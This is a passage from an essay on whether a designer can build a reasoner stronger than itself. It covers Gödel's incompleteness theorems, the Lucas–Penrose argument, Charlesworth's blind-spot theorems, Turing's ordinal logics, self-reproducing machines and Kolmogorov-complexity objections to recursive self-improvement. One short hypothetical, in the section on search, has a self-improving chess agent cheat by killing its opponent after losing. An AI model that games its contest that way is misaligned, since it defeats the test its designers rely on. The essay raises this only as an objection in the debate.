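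This works for the oracle because the oracle is not a computer. For a reasoner that is a computer program, "I am consistent" is a statement of the permitted kind, so the second incompleteness theorem still applies. Penrose's argument therefore implies that either human mathematical reasoning is not computational or people cannot be certain that it is sound. The second seems much easier to accept. It also allows a human designer to be the kind of reasoner the design argument describes.

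### People who contradict themselves

Putnam also suggested to Lucas in conversation that people might be inconsistent machines. Such a machine would prove even its own Gödel sentence, so Lucas could not cite that sentence as one it could not prove.

Lucas replies that human inconsistencies are "mistakes rather than set policies", more like a machine's occasional malfunctions than its normal operation. He says people try to remove a contradiction when they notice one in their beliefs, whereas an inconsistent machine would affirm both halves and every other statement too. He also considers a machine that rejects the longer proof whenever it has proved both a statement and its negation. He thinks this would be irrational, because the machine would accept a form of argument on one occasion and reject it on another only to avoid a contradiction.

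Human reasoning might also contain a contradiction that nobody ever finds. Early set theory seemed obviously right until logicians found a contradiction in it. In the retrospect, Lucas concedes that the Gödelian argument "can avail us nothing" against someone who says that human reason has a hidden flaw of this kind. He objects that this position undermines itself, because mechanists rely on rational argument and would have to admit that reason is inconsistent. But mathematicians who used the flawed set theory still proved many good theorems. A reasoner with a contradiction can be reliable elsewhere if it never uses the contradiction. It might also follow a paraconsistent logic, in which, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a contradiction does not imply every claim.

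Penrose agrees that individual mathematicians make frequent errors, and that even the whole mathematical community may fall short of the ideal. He is interested in what people can perceive in principle, since they can correct their errors against an impersonal standard. His critic Drew McDermott cited Alfred Kempe's 1879 "proof" that four colours are enough for any map, which stood for 11 years before Percy Heawood refuted it. Penrose considers this a typical correctable error, and says Kempe's attempt supplied an important ingredient of the successful 1976 proof. He warns that if mathematical reasoning were fundamentally unsound, all of science would collapse.

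Charlesworth doubts that Gödel's theorem can apply to actual people. Applying it directly assumes that people never make errors and that they reason solely by formal rules. Many false assumptions in applied mathematics do little harm if they are nearly true. For instance, the formula for the length of a circular orbit gives a good answer for a slightly elliptical one. But consistency must hold exactly, because the argument needs a statement that the person cannot deduce, and a person whose theorems contain even one contradiction can deduce every statement.

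Charlesworth cites psychological evidence against both assumptions. In experiments on estimating magnitudes, a third of participants gave answers off by roughly 30,000%. Turing, Gödel and Einstein all made mathematical errors in their own research. The psychologist Philip Johnson-Laird and his colleagues found evidence that people reason by using what they know about a subject to imagine how things might be, rather than by applying rules to the logical form of sentences. Charlesworth adds that a system like PA has theorems whose shortest proofs are too long for any brain to carry out.

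A wrong sum is stronger evidence of inconsistency than a bad estimate, which can be false without contradicting anything else a person believes. Peano arithmetic (PA) proves the right answer to every sum, so anyone whose system includes PA and who sincerely asserts a wrong answer has contradicted themselves. Almost everyone has done this. Saving the first premise therefore requires saying, as Lucas and Penrose do, that slips are not part of the person's system. But then the consistent formal system is an idealized version of the person rather than the actual person.

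Turing had already made a similar point about machines in a 1947 lecture on the Automatic Computing Engine, a computer he was helping to design. He considered an objection based on theorems showing that, for certain logical systems, no machine can sort every formula into provable and unprovable. A machine built for the job must therefore sometimes fail to answer, while a mathematician, according to the objection, would look for new methods and ought eventually to reach a decision. Turing asked for "fair play" for the machine, which could sometimes give a wrong answer instead of none. Mathematicians also make mistakes when they try new techniques, and people would give them another chance but would probably not give the machine one. He concluded that a machine that has to be infallible cannot also be intelligent, but that the theorems do not establish how intelligent a machine could be if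 it "makes no pretence at infallibility".

His remark applies equally to designers. Human engineers make no such pretence, and neither do AI systems that write code, test it and fix what breaks. An AI designer is a program, so a computer could in principle list everything the designer might assert, but the list may well contain contradictions.

A fallible but self-correcting machine is not always subject to Gödel's theorem, although Lucas claims it would be. For example, a program could go through all arithmetical statements in a fixed order, provisionally accept each one, and keep searching for contradictions. Whenever a statement turns out to conflict with Peano arithmetic (PA) and the accepted statements before it, the program switches to its negation. If PA is consistent, the program revises its answer on any given statement only finitely many times, and the set of statements it finally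 accepts is both consistent and complete.

Gödel's theorem permits this because no computer can list the final opinions. The program has no general way to determine whether it will later withdraw a statement. Some of its final opinions must also be false, by Tarski's theorem, because arithmetic can define the set of final opinions but not the set of truths. Lucas discusses a similar machine proposed by the logician Hartley Rogers and notes that it might accept the negation of a Gödel sentence. He thinks this would disqualify it as a model of the mind. That seems too strict, because people also hold false beliefs that they never find a reason to drop.

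### The error-free designer

The second theorem and the repaired argument both apply to an ideal designer who has unlimited time, makes no slips, and reasons from a fixed list of consistent axioms that includes PA.

However, it is unclear which ideal designer corresponds to a given person. Mathematicians disagree about which axioms to accept, and the same person may accept more of them over time. Penrose points out that anyone who believes what a system proves should also believe that the system is consistent. So a person who trusts PA has good reason to accept Con(PA) as a new axiom, then the consistency of the enlarged system, and so on. Gödel's theorem applies to each system in this sequence, but none of them is obviously the person's own.

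Other critics think the idealisation is too far removed from actual people. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports David Boyer's objection that everything a person ever says is finite, so a machine could reproduce it all. Lucas replies that he could easily outdo a recording of his life, and that the question is what a living mind could go on to do. Daniel Dennett complained that people don't just utter theorems, but also joke, make slips of the tongue and talk nonsense. Lucas answers that a machine that represents a person must still reproduce the arithmetic that some people can do, whatever else it does. This is a fair test for a model of the mind, but it doesn't show that a single consistent system governs everything a person asserts.

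If the ideal designer cannot prove something, neither can a real engineer who accepts only what follows from the same axioms and never makes a mistake, because the ideal designer can prove anything she can. The ideal designer's abilities don't all carry over to her, because some proofs would take more time than she has. The idealisation is therefore less of a problem for the design argument, which relies on something the designer cannot do, than for Lucas and Penrose, who rely on something people supposedly can do.

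But few engineers work like this one. They run experiments, trust colleagues, adopt new assumptions and try things they cannot justify. These methods may well produce a successor that works, even without a consistency proof from the engineers' original axioms. If an engineer did insist on proof, the obstacle would usually be more ordinary than Gödel's theorem, such as a proof that exists but is too long to finish.

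## What a single mind cannot fully understand about itself

The design argument depends on a limit on what designers can know about themselves. If people are not consistent formal systems, the incompleteness theorems don't directly establish that limit, but there may be another way to prove it. Gödel looked for one, and Charlesworth later proved a version of the limit that holds even for people who make mistakes.

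### Gödel's disjunction

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kurt Gödel*, Gödel argued in his 1951 Gibbs Lecture at Brown University that either the human mind "infinitely surpasses the powers of any finite machine", or there are arithmetical problems that no human mind can ever solve, or both. He meant problems about whether certain polynomial equations have whole-number solutions. He had already shown that the consistency of a formal system is equivalent to a problem of this kind.

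Suppose a machine could produce exactly the arithmetical statements that an ideal human mathematician could ever prove. Those statements would be the theorems of some formal system S. If S is consistent, then Con(S), the arithmetical statement that S is consistent, is true but can't be proved in S, so the mathematician can never prove it either. Therefore, either no machine can match the mathematician, or there is an arithmetical problem the mathematician can never solve.

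In *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I*, Koellner (2018) notes that the generally cautious Gödel called this disjunction a "mathematically established fact". Gödel believed that the mind surpasses every machine and that no mathematical truth is beyond it. He didn't think he could prove this, but he expected a proof once someone had resolved the paradoxes about concepts that apply to themselves, such as truth.

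He also thought both claims counted against materialism. If the mind surpasses all machines, it must be more than the brain, which appears to be a finite machine made of neurons. If there are unsolvable problems, mathematics can't be just a human creation, because a creator must know every property of what he creates.

Ordinary programming refutes that last premise, which would otherwise matter a great deal to anyone designing a mind. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Charlesworth (2014), in *The Comprehensibility Theorem and the Foundations of Artificial Intelligence*, points out that a program to search for a counterexample needs fewer than two dozen lines. Anyone who wrote it in Fermat's day would have created a program that runs forever, but mathematicians took over 350 years to prove that it does.

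### Whose mind?

Gödel's argument is about an idealized mind rather than any actual person's. In another context, he reportedly said that by "mind" he meant an individual mind with an unlimited life span. The argument also assumes that this mind never contradicts itself and reaches mathematical conclusions only by deduction.

The logician Solomon Feferman, editor-in-chief of the posthumous edition of the lecture, objected to this "highly idealized" concept. Charlesworth (2016) reports in *A Theorem about Computationalism and "Absolute" Truth* that Feferman also complained that Gödel had not mathematically defined "the human mind", "infinitely surpasses" or the "evident axioms" that the mind is supposed to recognise. Without these definitions, the disjunction is not precise enough to prove. Gödel never published it, although he lived until 1978. Charlesworth suggests that Gödel may have failed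 to find a precise version, or come to doubt the idealisation.

*The Problematic Nature of Gödel's Disjunctions* (2020) makes the more basic objection that Gödel's use of the phrase "mathematically established" is a logical mistake. It argues that any conclusion about the human mind must depend partly on assumptions from outside mathematics.

Koellner partly defends Gödel by stating the assumptions as a set of axioms called EAT, which govern provability in a given formal system, provability by an ideal mind, and truth. Gödel's disjunction is a theorem of EAT. However, results by the logicians William Reinhardt and Timothy Carlson show that the mind's superiority to machines cannot be proved in EAT, even though EAT seems to include everything that Lucas and similar authors assume.

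This is compatible with the objection, because EAT proves the disjunction for any mind that satisfies its axioms, but mathematics cannot show that a human mind does. Koellner is sceptical of the terms of the debate and compares joining it to entering Kafka's castle, where one accepts an implausible scenario and then proceeds rationally.

Reinhardt's own version of the disjunction, from 1986, applies to any set of true arithmetical statements, whether or not a mind produced it. Either the set leaves out some arithmetical truth, or, for every machine that lists only arithmetical truths, it contains a truth that the machine does not list. If the set leaves nothing out, the second alternative holds because, by Tarski's theorem, no machine lists exactly the truths of arithmetic. A machine that lists only truths must therefore miss some that the set contains.

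This result is rigorous, but it applies to every set of truths, including the empty set. Reinhardt wanted to read the set as everything "provable by the human mind", but Charlesworth regards that reading as fatally flawed because nobody can make the phrase precise. The result still assumes that the mind never proves anything false.

### A theorem for reasoners who make mistakes

Charlesworth's COAT theorem drops that assumption. COAT stands for "Computationalism-impossible Or 'Absolute' Truth". An "absolute" truth holds without any further hypothesis, as 0 + 0 = 0 does.

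Charlesworth defines an agent as any function from a set of natural numbers to the natural numbers. The inputs encode questions and the outputs encode answers. To treat a person as an agent, one gives her a question, allows her no outside help, and records her first answer. The time she takes doesn't matter, and she may never answer. Charlesworth compares her to a chess player, who cannot consult books or take back a move.

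An agent can be wrong about anything. Someone who denies that 18 + 25 = 43 is still an agent, and her mistake doesn't affect her other answers. An agent can even give opposite answers to the same question written in two different codes, without the effect a contradiction has in an ordinary formal system, where it makes every statement provable.

The theorem concerns questions of the form "Does program P halt?", to which the agent must reply either that P halts or that it doesn't. For any agent A, at least one of the following is true:

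1. No program can reproduce A's answers.
2. There is a specific program P such that A cannot correctly answer whether P halts.

Charlesworth calls the second possibility a "blind spot". If some program does reproduce A's answers, a mechanical procedure can convert that program into a question in A's blind spot.

To prove this, suppose a program S reproduces A's answers. Use S to write a new program P with these instructions:

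1. Run S on the question "Does P halt?"
2. If S answers that P halts, loop forever.
3. If S answers that P does not halt, stop.

P can refer to itself because it receives its own code as input, as in the proof of the halting theorem. Suppose we ask A whether P halts. If A says yes, S gives the same answer and P loops forever, so A is wrong. If A says no, P halts, so A is wrong again. If A never answers, neither does S, and P waits forever at its first instruction. In that case P doesn't halt, but A hasn't said so.

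Unlike the usual proof of the halting theorem, Charlesworth's proof applies to any program that answers questions about whether programs halt, even if fewer than 1% of its answers are correct, and it produces a question that the program gets wrong or leaves unanswered.

Charlesworth first considers showing the agent one statement at a time and asking whether it is true. Under that test, a simple program that always replies "true" would never fail to recognise a truth, so the theorem would be false. Making the agent choose between two opposite statements prevents this. But the theorem leaves open whether an agent with a blind spot would accept the correct statement if it saw that statement alone.

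An AI system that runs on an ordinary computer is a program, so it must have a blind spot. This is true even if it uses pseudorandom numbers, since a program generates those too. The theorem leaves open whether people have one. Someone who is 90% sure that a program could reproduce a particular person's answers should be at least 90% sure that the person has a blind spot.

### From a blind spot to self-ignorance

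A blind spot is a failure to answer one question, so Charlesworth adds a criterion to conclude that no entity fully comprehends itself. It comes from the computer scientist Donald Knuth, who wrote in 1973 that "a person does not really understand something until after teaching it to a computer", meaning expressing it as an algorithm. In Charlesworth's version, which he calls Knuth's Thesis, fully understanding a physical phenomenon requires, among other things, being able to make deductions about a program that accurately simulates it.

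Charlesworth then argues that no real-world entity fully comprehends itself, whether or not a program can reproduce its answers. If no program can, nobody can fully understand the entity, because there is no accurate program to reason about. If some program can, the entity has a blind spot concerning a variant of that program. He applies this argument to individual people, finite sets of people and any other real-world entity.

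When no program can reproduce the entity's answers, the argument relies entirely on Knuth's criterion and not on the theorem. The criterion is doubtful in that case. No program can predict exactly when each atom in a radioactive sample will decay, but a physicist who knows the decay law arguably understands the process as well as anyone could. If human thought depended on genuine randomness in the brain, which Charlesworth allows is possible, people might understand thought in a similar way.

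When an accurate program does exist, the argument depends on how much the blind spot matters. P halts exactly when A answers that it doesn't, so asking A whether P halts amounts to asking, "Will you answer no to this question?" Nobody can answer that correctly, however intelligent. The question resembles Whiteley's sentence, which Lucas cannot consistently assert but everyone else can. A bystander who hears A's answer knows whether P halts, and so does A if A understands how P works.

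The blind spot may therefore limit what an agent can reply without limiting what it knows. Suppose a woman knows that P contains an exact simulation of her. She can work out that either answer would be wrong and decide to say nothing. She can then correctly conclude that P will never halt, though she can't give this as her answer.

She may not know that the simulation is of her. Then P looks to her like any other long program, and she may confidently give the wrong answer. Benacerraf had already described this kind of ignorance, in which a person doesn't know which program she is.

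Also, P may well be too long for the person to read in a lifetime, because it contains a complete simulation of her. Charlesworth's definitions allow for this, and a question about P would then get no answer. She would have a blind spot for P, but also for every other program of that length, including programs unrelated to her.

### Rocks, special questions and Knuth

The theorem applies even to a rock. A rock never answers anything, so a program that never produces output simulates its answers perfectly, and the rock therefore has a blind spot. Charlesworth gives this example himself, along with a comatose person. He replies that self-comprehension is only an interesting question when both the entity doing the understanding and the one to be understood have a high level of cognition.

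The proof is the same for a rock as for a genius, so it doesn't depend on how complicated a mind is. It therefore doesn't support the idea that minds are too complex to understand themselves, or imply that a more intelligent mind would understand itself less well.

Another objection is that the theorem yields only one peculiar question, which someone has to build from a simulation of the agent. Charlesworth replies that the results of Gödel and Turing looked just as narrow at first. For many years after 1931, most mathematicians probably saw no connection between Gödel's theorem and their own problems. Then, in 1963, Paul Cohen completed the proof that ZFC cannot settle the continuum hypothesis, a well-known conjecture about the sizes of infinite sets. Similarly, in 1953 Henry Rice used the halting theorem to show that no program can correctly decide, for every program, any nontrivial question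 about what that program computes.

These precedents show that the COAT theorem could lead to broader results about fallible agents, but they don't provide any. In 2019, Charlesworth posed the open question of what other theorems of this kind there might be. As far as current results show, an agent with one unanswerable question could still correctly answer every question about itself that it has any practical reason to ask.

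Knuth's criterion is the weakest part of the argument. Knuth was recommending computer science as preparation for understanding other subjects, such as chemistry and music, and Charlesworth gets his thesis by taking the remark literally. In the 2014 article, Charlesworth declines to take a position on it.

He also requires a person to understand the program, not just have an accurate one. In 2019 he added that developing a machine learning program that teaches itself from data does not meet Knuth's criterion, because people often use machine learning precisely when they don't understand how to do a task themselves. The criterion therefore only replaces the problem of understanding a mind with the problem of understanding a program.

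The COAT theorem does not show that people or AI systems lack an everyday understanding of themselves, the kind that lets a person explain, repair and improve a program. If comprehending a program means correctly answering every question about how it and its variants behave, almost nobody comprehends any program. By that standard, mathematicians did not comprehend the short Fermat program until Andrew Wiles published his proof in 1995, although any programmer could have explained what each line did.

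### What an agent cannot deduce about its own simulation

Charlesworth's earlier Comprehensibility Theorem comes closer to what people usually mean by understanding a program. It concerns an agent that examines a program S that tries to answer halting questions. For every such question, the agent must be able to prove whether S gives a wrong answer. If S gives an answer, the agent must also be able to prove what that answer is, whenever a proof exists. The theorem states that an agent with these abilities, and a modest ability to draw further conclusions, can prove that it outperforms S on at least one halting question.

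The question is built from S by the method above. If the agent proves that S answers it wrongly, the agent knows that the opposite answer is right. If the agent proves that S does not answer it wrongly, then S must give no answer, so the agent knows that P never halts. In both cases the agent can correctly answer a question that S cannot.

Suppose that S is an exact simulation of the agent. The agent would answer the question correctly and S would not, which is impossible because they always give the same answers. So no agent can make all of these deductions about its own simulation. This argument doesn't rely on Knuth's criterion. It requires the agent's proofs about S to be correct, but the agent can be wrong about anything else.

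By the same reasoning, a designer cannot make all of these deductions about a successor that correctly answers every halting question the designer does. But a successor could be far more capable than its designer overall and still fail on the question built from its own program, as every program does. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out that a designer could comprehend, even in this demanding sense, a successor that is better at nearly everything.

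Charlesworth acknowledges that the Comprehensibility Theorem restricts only deductive self-comprehension. An agent may still learn about itself by experiment or from other people's observations. *On Controllability of AI* (2020), a paper on AI safety, cites the theorem and infers more broadly that a system that doesn't comprehend itself could not explain itself. This follows only if explaining oneself means giving a complete account. A system that cannot prove everything about its own answers might still correctly explain why it refused a loan or chose a chess move.

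Charlesworth also suggests that self-comprehension "in some form" might be essential to a kind of reflection that helps agents improve themselves. He doesn't argue that this has to be the complete self-comprehension his theorems rule out. People improve their memory, arithmetic and chess with only a rough idea of how their brains work.

These results also do not limit what an agent can build. Charlesworth compares Knuth's criterion to a sentence that the physicist Richard Feynman left on his blackboard when he died: "What I cannot create, I do not understand." In both, understanding something requires being able to make it. The design argument needs the reverse, that making something requires understanding it. Charlesworth's proof includes a small example of making without understanding, since the procedure that builds P copies all of S and adds a few instructions without examining how S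 works.

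## Building a stronger reasoner without fully understanding it

Charlesworth's procedure lets someone build a program without understanding it, but the program is no better than the original. A better test of the premise that design requires full understanding is whether a designer can make something that proves more than the designer does. This is easy in formal systems, where adding one axiom is enough.

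### Adding one axiom

A designer that accepts only what Peano arithmetic (PA) proves can take a program that lists PA's theorems and add Con(PA), the statement that PA is consistent, to the program's axioms. The new program, S₁, lists everything that follows from PA's axioms and Con(PA) together, including PA's Gödel sentence. If PA is consistent, it does not prove Con(PA), so S₁ proves strictly more than its designer.

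By inspecting the code, the designer can prove that S₁ proves everything PA does, as well as Con(PA). But, as in the repaired argument, it cannot prove that S₁ is consistent, because that would also prove PA consistent.

The designer cannot even prove that S₁ is stronger than PA. That would require proving that PA lacks some theorem of S₁. An inconsistent system proves every statement, so this would again amount to proving that PA is consistent. The designer can prove only that if PA is consistent, S₁ is stronger. Similarly, a designer limited to the proofs of any other consistent formal system with enough arithmetic can write a stronger successor but can't prove that it is stronger.

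One could object that the designer chose the axiom using knowledge that can't be derived in PA. The designer could instead have added the false axiom "PA is inconsistent". If PA is consistent, the resulting program also proves strictly more than PA and never contradicts itself. Judging only by what PA can prove, the false axiom even looks safer. PA proves that if PA is consistent, it remains consistent when "PA is inconsistent" is added, which is the second theorem formalized in PA. PA does not prove that if PA is consistent, then S₁ is too. If it did, S₁, which has Con(PA) as an axiom, could prove its own consistency and would therefore be inconsistent.

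So a designer who wants the true axiom needs some reason for choosing it besides a proof in PA. One reason is that PA's axioms seem plainly true of the numbers, and another is that nobody has ever derived a contradiction from them. In *Complexity and Intelligence*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) imagines the first intelligent beings in a simulated universe reasoning about PA, "This has never produced a contradiction, so it probably never will", and then programming PA into their AI. Such experience is good evidence, though not proof. A designer with no evidence could build both programs, and one of them would be sound.

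S₁ still can't prove Goodstein's theorem, and couldn't even if the designer added every true statement of the form "this program never halts". But the new axiom also shortens some proofs of theorems that PA already had. Andrzej Ehrenfeucht and Jan Mycielski showed in 1971 that for any computable function f, however fast it grows, some theorem of PA has a proof of length n in S₁ but no proof in PA shorter than f(n). Some theorems therefore have proofs in S₁ short enough to write down, even though their shortest proofs in PA would not fit in the observable universe.

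### Repeating the step

S₁ can improve on itself in the same way, by writing a program S₂ that adds Con(S₁). S₂ can then write S₃, and so on. Each system proves the consistency of the one before it, but not its own. Turing studied such sequences in "Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals" (1939). He continued them past the finite stages using ordinals, which extend counting into the infinite. A program can list the axioms of S₁, S₂, S₃ and so on, so together they form another formal system, at stage ω, the first infinite ordinal. Adding that system's consistency statement gives stage ω + 1.

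Each stage requires trust in a further assumption. Moving to S₁ requires trust that PA is consistent, and moving to S₂ requires trust that PA remains consistent when Con(PA) is added. The second assumption does not follow automatically from the first, because some consistent systems become inconsistent when they gain an axiom stating their own consistency. For example, PA plus "PA is inconsistent" proves its own inconsistency, so the new axiom would contradict it.

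Someone who believes that PA is sound has a reason to accept every finite stage. If PA proves only truths, then Con(PA) is true. S₁ therefore has only true axioms, so it is sound too, and the same reasoning applies to S₂ and each later finite stage. None of these systems can express the full argument, because by Tarski's theorem their language cannot define arithmetical truth.

At the infinite stages, the designer must also trust a description, which is a program that specifies the earlier systems. Someone has to judge that it specifies them correctly. Turing proved that if a program R never halts, then some description of stage ω + 1 leads to a system that proves R never halts. This looks like a way around incompleteness, since it covers every true statement that a program never halts.

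The proof uses a description of stage ω that lists S₁, S₂, S₃ and so on for as long as R keeps running. If R ever stops, the description switches to listing stage ω + 1, the stage after the one it is supposed to describe. The system at stage ω would then contain an axiom stating its own consistency, which would make it inconsistent. Stage ω + 1 has the consistency of stage ω as an axiom, so it can prove that R never stops. But only someone who already knows that R never stops can tell that the description is correct.

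Turing attributed this judgement to what he called intuition. He wanted a logic that makes clear which steps rely on intuition and which are purely mechanical. Others had hoped to do without intuition entirely. *Gödel and Turing on Mathematical Intuition* (Beccuti, 2024) notes that the mathematician Hans Hahn saw the history of mathematics as a move from the intuitive to the formal that would end by eliminating intuition. In Turing's sequences, the mechanical part can grow without limit, but someone still has to decide which extensions to believe.

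### Machines whose offspring prove more

A machine can carry out the repeated step without a person at each stage. This goes against an old intuition. *Theoretical Background*, a survey of research on self-replicating machines, describes the common belief in a "necessary degeneracy", the idea that machines can only make machines less complex than themselves. People say that an assembly line can make cars, but no number of cars could make an assembly line. Another objection is that a machine would have to comprehend itself to copy itself, and that a part can't comprehend the whole.

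John von Neumann, who had independently found the second incompleteness theorem, designed a machine in the late 1940s that meets both objections. As *From Idea to Reality* explains, it has a building unit that can construct any machine from a description on a tape, a copying unit that duplicates tapes, and a control unit that coordinates the other two. If the tape describes the machine itself, the machine builds a duplicate and gives it a copy of the tape. The machine first follows the tape as instructions and then copies it without interpreting it, so the description doesn't have to contain a description of itself, which would have to contain another, and so on forever.

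In one version, the machine moves around in a "sea" of spare parts, picking up one at a time and throwing it back if it isn't the one the tape specifies. *Theoretical Background* says that the machine makes its duplicate "without really understanding what it is doing".

Random changes to the tape produce different offspring. According to *From Idea to Reality*, von Neumann showed that such changes could lead to machines capable of more complex tasks than their parents. Improvement isn't guaranteed, since most random changes to a complicated machine would damage it. *Theoretical Background* adds that he said little about whether a line of machines can be proved to get better with each generation.

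The logician John Myhill gave a partial answer in "The Abstract Theory of Self-Reproduction" (1964). The computer scientist John Case reports in *Directions for Computability Theory Beyond Pure Mathematical* that Myhill considered machines that build mirror images of themselves, and others that, without mutation or selection, "deterministically evolve with each generation a better automatic theorem prover".

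In the PA example, such a line can start with a machine whose tape holds PA's axioms and an instruction to build a copy of itself whose tape has one more axiom, the statement that the axioms on the parent's tape are consistent. A machine can write that statement mechanically, so the same instruction works for every generation. If PA is sound, this can continue forever, with each new machine proving everything its parent does and more.

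"Better" here means only able to prove more theorems. The offspring need not be faster, or more capable at anything except mathematics. Gödel's theorem also still applies to the whole line of machines. As Lucas said of machines that keep adding Gödel sentences, a finite rule generates all the additions, so the line has a Gödel sentence that none of its machines ever proves. This matters for his comparison between machines and minds, but each machine can still prove more theorems than its parent.

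In a 1952 paper that Case quotes, Myhill called the theorems of Gödel and Alonzo Church "psychological laws", although he later stopped favouring the idea that people are essentially algorithmic. In Case's 1974 extension of Myhill's work, a designer can give the machines in a line whatever computing abilities she likes, separately from their ability to build. For any number n, there is a line that returns to the original machine after n + 1 generations, and another whose nth descendant is sterile. A machine's computing abilities therefore put no general limit on those of its offspring, as long as both stay within what ordinary programs can do.

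### Concessions from Lucas and Gödel

Lucas himself allowed that people might build a mind. In his 1961 paper, he discussed Turing's suggestion that machines, like nuclear piles, might behave differently above some critical size. Lucas thought this sounded implausible but might be true. A sufficiently complex machine might become unpredictable even in principle and begin to have a mind of its own. He would then no longer count it as a machine in his argument. Its makers would have created a mind from electrical components, much as parents create one when they have children. He later made the same point about silicon.

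The comparison with parents fits because parents can have a child cleverer than themselves without knowing how a brain works. Lucas doesn't claim that the artificial mind would be cleverer than its makers, but his argument gives no reason why it couldn't be, since it concerns how minds operate rather than how they are made. His condition for escaping the argument is harder to accept, because a program on an ordinary computer is still a program however complicated it becomes. Complexity alone would therefore not exempt it from Gödel's theorem.

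Gödel made a concession that bears more directly on the design argument. He held that, for all anyone had proved, a theorem-proving machine equivalent to human mathematical intuition might exist, and people might even discover it by experience. But they could not prove that it was equivalent, or even that all its theorems about the natural numbers were correct. Hao Wang, a logician who discussed philosophy with Gödel at length, reported this view in *From Mathematics to Philosophy* (1974).

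Gödel had said something similar in his 1951 Gibbs Lecture. If a finite rule produced all the axioms that people find evident, we could recognise the truth of one axiom after another, but we could never know with mathematical certainty that all of them were true. At most we could have the certainty that comes from many successful instances. Gödel did not believe that such a rule exists, but he accepted that his theorems had not excluded it.

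His machine would only equal human mathematicians. But suppose people did find a sound machine M whose theorems were exactly the statements that human intuition could ever establish. Con(M) would then be true, and no human could ever prove it. The builders could still add it to M as an axiom because M had been reliable so far, and the new machine would prove more than any human mathematician could. So if Gödel's possibility is real, people could build a machine that is stronger than they are, even in the argument's own sense.

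### The argument from complexity

Another argument against self-improvement is based on how much information programs contain. In the mailing-list message *Is there a model for RSI?*, Matt Mahoney (2008) asked whether anyone had a working model of recursive self-improvement. He listed several arguments against it, including that a program cannot output a program of greater algorithmic complexity.

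The algorithmic complexity of an output, also called its Kolmogorov complexity, is the length of the shortest program that produces it. A string of a million zeros has low complexity, because a short program can print it. A string of a million random digits almost certainly has high complexity, because no program much shorter than the string will produce it.

The limit is easy to prove. Suppose that program A runs without any input and outputs program B. Then A is a program that produces B, so the shortest such program can't be longer than A. Small gains can't add up to much over many generations either. Specifying A's millionth descendant takes only A, a short instruction to follow the line of descent, and the number one million. The limit therefore rises very slowly, with the number of digits in the generation number.

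This argument applies to intelligence only if a more intelligent program must contain more information, and Yudkowsky rejects that premise. Random noise has the highest complexity, but filling a computer's memory with it would not make the computer cleverer. He also argues that the whole universe may have lower complexity than the Earth. If a few equations determine everything that happens, a program of perhaps 500 bits could generate all of it, whereas a program that prints only the Earth also has to specify where the Earth is. The figure of 500 bits is a guess, and the universe may have started in a state that takes far more information to describe, but it is still mathematically true that a short program can produce extremely intricate output.

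*Contra Anton on Kolmogorov complexity and recursive self improvement*, a forum post, makes the same objection to a later version of the argument, about programs that make predictions. A reader of the post gives the example of two programs that predict the path of a ball thrown on the Moon. One stores a hundred measurements of the path and draws straight lines between them. The other calculates a parabola from only the ball's starting position, its velocity and the Moon's gravity. The second program contains less information and predicts better.

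Some other readers defended a narrower version of the argument. If the first program is already the shortest possible for its level of accuracy, a more accurate program may have to be longer, and the first program could not then produce it unaided. This is right, but it applies to almost no actual program, because people don't write the shortest program for a job and would have no general way of recognising it if they did.

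The premise is appealing partly because of a theorem about the halting problem. Suppose a program correctly decides whether each program up to some length halts. The usual construction turns it into a slightly longer program that the original cannot decide correctly, so that length can't exceed the original program's own length by more than a small constant. A program therefore needs a lot of information to solve the halting problem for long programs. But it does not follow that giving a program more information will improve it.

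Yudkowsky overstated this last point. He wrote that he would "drop dead of shock" at a Turing machine with 500 states that solved the halting problem for all machines with up to 50. (Turing machines are simple idealised computers, and the number of states measures the size of their program.) Readers pointed out that such a machine exists. It could contain the 50-state machine that runs longest before halting, use it to count that number of steps, and run any other machine with up to 50 states for just as long. Any machine still running after that will never halt. Yudkowsky agreed, but added that no amount of thought or experience would let even a superintelligence identify this machine, unless it used a method of reasoning that was bound to go wrong somewhere.

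### Search, computing time and data

Complexity also doesn't measure how long a program runs. *Contra Anton* compares two versions of AlphaZero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself. One version has played a single game and the other has played 10²⁰. Their complexity is almost the same, because their source code differs only in the few characters that specify the number of games, but the second version is the stronger player.

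Mahoney also listed the argument, which Yampolskiy later tried out, that an agent able to reliably produce a more intelligent one would already be that intelligent. Yudkowsky mocks this reasoning as the theory that Einstein's mother must have been "one heck of a physicist". His more serious example is a short program that simulates the evolution of 10⁴⁴ organisms, about as many as have ever lived on Earth by one estimate, and prints out the winner. The winner is no more complex, in the technical sense, than the rules of the competition, but it could do many things that neither the rules nor their author could.

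A search like this needs a test of success. In his original message, Mahoney excluded evolution guided by an external test, as well as outside information about how to improve, because he wanted agents that work out for themselves how to become more intelligent. Five days later he suggested that agents could set themselves problems that are hard to solve but easy to check, such as finding the prime factors of a huge number, winning at chess or proving theorems. In one of his models, an agent makes a randomly altered copy of itself and plays chess against it, and the loser dies.

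He then found several faults in the idea. The copy might cheat by killing its opponent after losing its queen. The agents might eventually solve chess completely and have nothing left to improve. Above all, nobody knows how to prove that a problem of this kind is hard. People think factoring is hard mainly because many have tried and failed to find a fast method, so solving such a problem shows only that an agent is slightly better than the people who failed. Mahoney also thought choosing hard problems takes as much intelligence as solving them.

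These objections are fair when applied to agents that have to invent all their own tests, but weaker against a designer who can use problems that other people have already found. Mathematics has many famous questions that generations of experts failed to answer, and a machine that answers one has done better than all those experts on that question. Mahoney later posted a self-improving program of his own, in September 2008, and called it "rather trivial".

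The argument also assumes that the program takes no input, as the theorem about complexity requires. A program that reads, observes or experiments can end up containing far more information than its author gave it. Mahoney himself mentioned that human genes hold about 10⁷ bits of information, while the brains they produce can learn about 10⁹ bits. But greater intelligence can't make up for missing observations. For example, a more intelligent successor still couldn't work out how a hidden coin had landed.

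Yudkowsky doubts that outside data adds much in mathematics, at least in principle. A closed system with unlimited memory could simulate every experience it might have and its own reaction to each, so it could find on its own any proof it might learn from outside. Real machines have limited memory, and a textbook saves them a great deal of work.

He accepts that a mind cut off from the world has a limit. For example, it should not be able to work out the longest time that any 100-state Turing machine runs before halting. But he puts that limit at the level of a civilisation vastly larger than the visible universe, so it would hardly affect anyone trying to build a machine more intelligent than a person.

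### Training as design without comprehension

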